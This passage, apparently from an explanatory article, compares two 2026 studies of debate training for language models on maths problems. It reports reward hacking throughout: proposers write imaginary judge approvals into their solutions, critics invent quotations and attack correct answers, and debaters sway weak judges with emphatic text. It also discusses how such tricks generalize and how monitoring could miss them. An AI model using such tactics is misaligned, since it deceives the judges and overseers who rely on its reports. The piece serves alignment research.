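The DeepMind team measured the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Unlike plain accuracy, it does not reward a judge for approving nearly everything. The coefficient fell steadily with a lone proposer but held up for much longer with debate.

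The lone proposer's main trick was to write the judge's opinion into its own solution. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such an opinion or text impersonating an opponent, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in that order during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The proposer reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or already typed, which gives 2⁷, or 128. This overlooks letter 9, which may already be typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the total is 704.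 The proposer then wrote several paragraphs in which an imaginary critic found no flaw and an imaginary judge approved. The real judge repeated the proposer's reasoning and approved the wrong answer.

With a critic present, the proposer stopped doing this, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic could be useful within its word limit. One problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and the proposer answered about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that no three positive numbers produce that value, because the equation whose roots they should be has only one real root in that case. The judge ruled against the proposer. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so the critic had caught an error in the first decimal place.

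### What the word limit bought and what it cost

The result depends on the limit on speech length. The judge favoured long arguments, so in preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's speeches grew longer until it won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The DeepMind team believes that hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the rules restrain the players.

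The limit did not make the critic honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It either pointed to steps that the proposer really had skipped or quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. When limited to 150 words, it used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

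A short critique also leaves no room to explain a subtle error. The team's post acknowledges that a limit strict enough to prevent hacking may keep the critic from making substantive points, and that the judge would then miss flaws it could have understood. The limit may also explain part of the remaining gap between the proposer trained with debate and the one trained on true answers, but the team does not know why debate levelled off where it did.

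A second experiment suggests that the length of the critique is only part of the difficulty. The team kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for that, but made slow progress when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It had trouble persuading the judge even though it could often tell which solutions were right, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or because the judge tended to keep its initial judgment.

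The DeepMind team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer was given an extra rebuttal, it relied on capital letters and accusations against the critic. The rebuttal still made the judge much steadier, even though neither debater was behaving as the designers had hoped.

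The team says it tolerates this because only the proposer's first speech is used in deployment. It compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The comparison works if the critic's habits stay confined to that role. But both roles share one set of parameters, so the model that learns to invent quotations as a critic also answers users later. Neither study measured whether the habit carries over, and the DeepMind team fears reward hacking because such habits can spread.

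### Why the two studies disagree

In both studies, proposals were more accurate with a critic than without one, at least when the judge was weaker than the debaters. The studies' results for the judge differed.

| | Wells and colleagues | DeepMind team |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Two hardest levels of MATH, mostly within the model's ability at the start | Harder competition problems, about a third of them beyond it |
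| Trained model | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weaker judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Limit on the critic's speech | 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words | 50 to 150 words |
| Last speaker | The critic | The critic in the main version, the proposer in the version with a rebuttal |
| Judge in training | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Mostly stable |

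*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the difference mainly to the problems used. The Qwen model could already solve most of MATH, so it had little left to learn. The paper suggests this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind model had room to improve at both solving problems and criticising solutions. It was also more capable, and training could adjust all its parameters.

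Easy problems may also push a critic towards dishonesty. If 95% of the solutions are correct, a critic that attacks only real errors wins 5% of the debates and can win more only by attacking correct solutions. If 65% are correct, honest criticism can win 35%, so the critic can gain more by getting better at finding errors. Neither team tested this explanation, and it can be only a partial one because the DeepMind critic also ended up attacking nearly everything.

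The word limit probably matters more. Without it, the DeepMind critic also won almost every debate, even with hard problems and a strong model. Speaking last, which Wells and colleagues blamed, is not enough on its own to make the judge fail, since the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main version. DeepMind's weakened judge, which was easily swayed, behaved more like the Llama judge. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by giving the Qwen critic a 100-word limit on the same MATH problems.

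The two teams' results also leave open whether the critic needs training. The DeepMind team found in preliminary runs that fixed critics were no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N tests had suggested otherwise, since selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing. Those tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose ordinary critiques may already have been good enough. A proposer that keeps learning also has more time to adapt to a fixed critic than a best-of-N search gives it.

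### What trained debaters did that people had not

The people who attacked OpenAI's rules relied on evasion, ambiguity and arguments too large to check. Trained models found much cruder tactics, such as writing the judge's verdict into a speech. A skilled human debater would be unlikely to think of this, or would expect the judge to dismiss it. Training does not rule out tactics that look foolish, so it can find weaknesses specific to AI judges that a person playing the liar would overlook.

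Training also changed which debaters lied. In the 2026 studies, no debater had to defend a wrong answer, and much of the dishonesty came from critics attacking correct answers. Checking only for lies in defence of wrong answers would miss this.

Instructions had little lasting effect. The DeepMind team told some critics to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, and told others to find the strongest evidence against the proposer. Both groups developed the same habits because the reward was the same. In another experiment, the team told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because being right was an easier way to win, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as an ordinary proposer. A critic told to mislead the weakened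 judge kept inventing errors throughout, because this kept earning rewards.

This is limited good news for debate, since the rewards favoured right answers from a model instructed to lie. But lying on instruction is a mild form of dishonesty, and the team did not test models that had learned deception in earlier training.

The failures also took time to appear. The lone proposer looked fine until its accuracy peaked, and the Llama judge held up for about 50 steps. The DeepMind team looked for another problem that only training can reveal, a cycle in which debaters forget how to expose lies and then start lying again. It matched proposers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later in the run. Both sides improved early in training and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling. The comparison covered only nearby versions, so it might have missed a slow cycle.

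Tricks that work on the judge may also generalize to new problems better than mathematical skill does. When the team trained on a fifth of the problems, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems, while a model that learned to please the judge kept more of its reward on them. This is probably because a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A model could therefore learn a trick from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

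Neither 2026 team reported an obfuscated argument, but their debates were too short to contain one. When a maths problem has one numerical answer, the judge can also check the result by solving the problem.

### What a training run cannot show

Researchers can detect judge hacking only because they know the right answers. The DeepMind team did not use the answers in the reward, but needed them to see that accuracy was falling while the judge's approval rose. Developers most want debate for tasks without known answers, such as judging a research plan, where the same run would show only rising approval. The team suggests using a stronger AI judge that takes no part in training in place of known answers. This would catch tricks that work only on the weaker judge but miss any that work on both.

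An answer key also gives only the final number, so a critic who exposes a bad step in a solution that still reaches the right answer has argued for the wrong verdict. A judge who notices the bad step has to solve the problem itself to know whether the answer is right, which removes much of the advantage of debate.

The judges in these runs were also AI models, in DeepMind's case from the same family as the debaters, so training gave the critics no incentive to learn the biases that mislead human judges. Debate training is slower than training the proposer alone. DeepMind's runs needed a learning rate four times lower to stay stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A model may also never try a winning strategy it is capable of, so a run in which the judge stays accurate does not rule out such a strategy.
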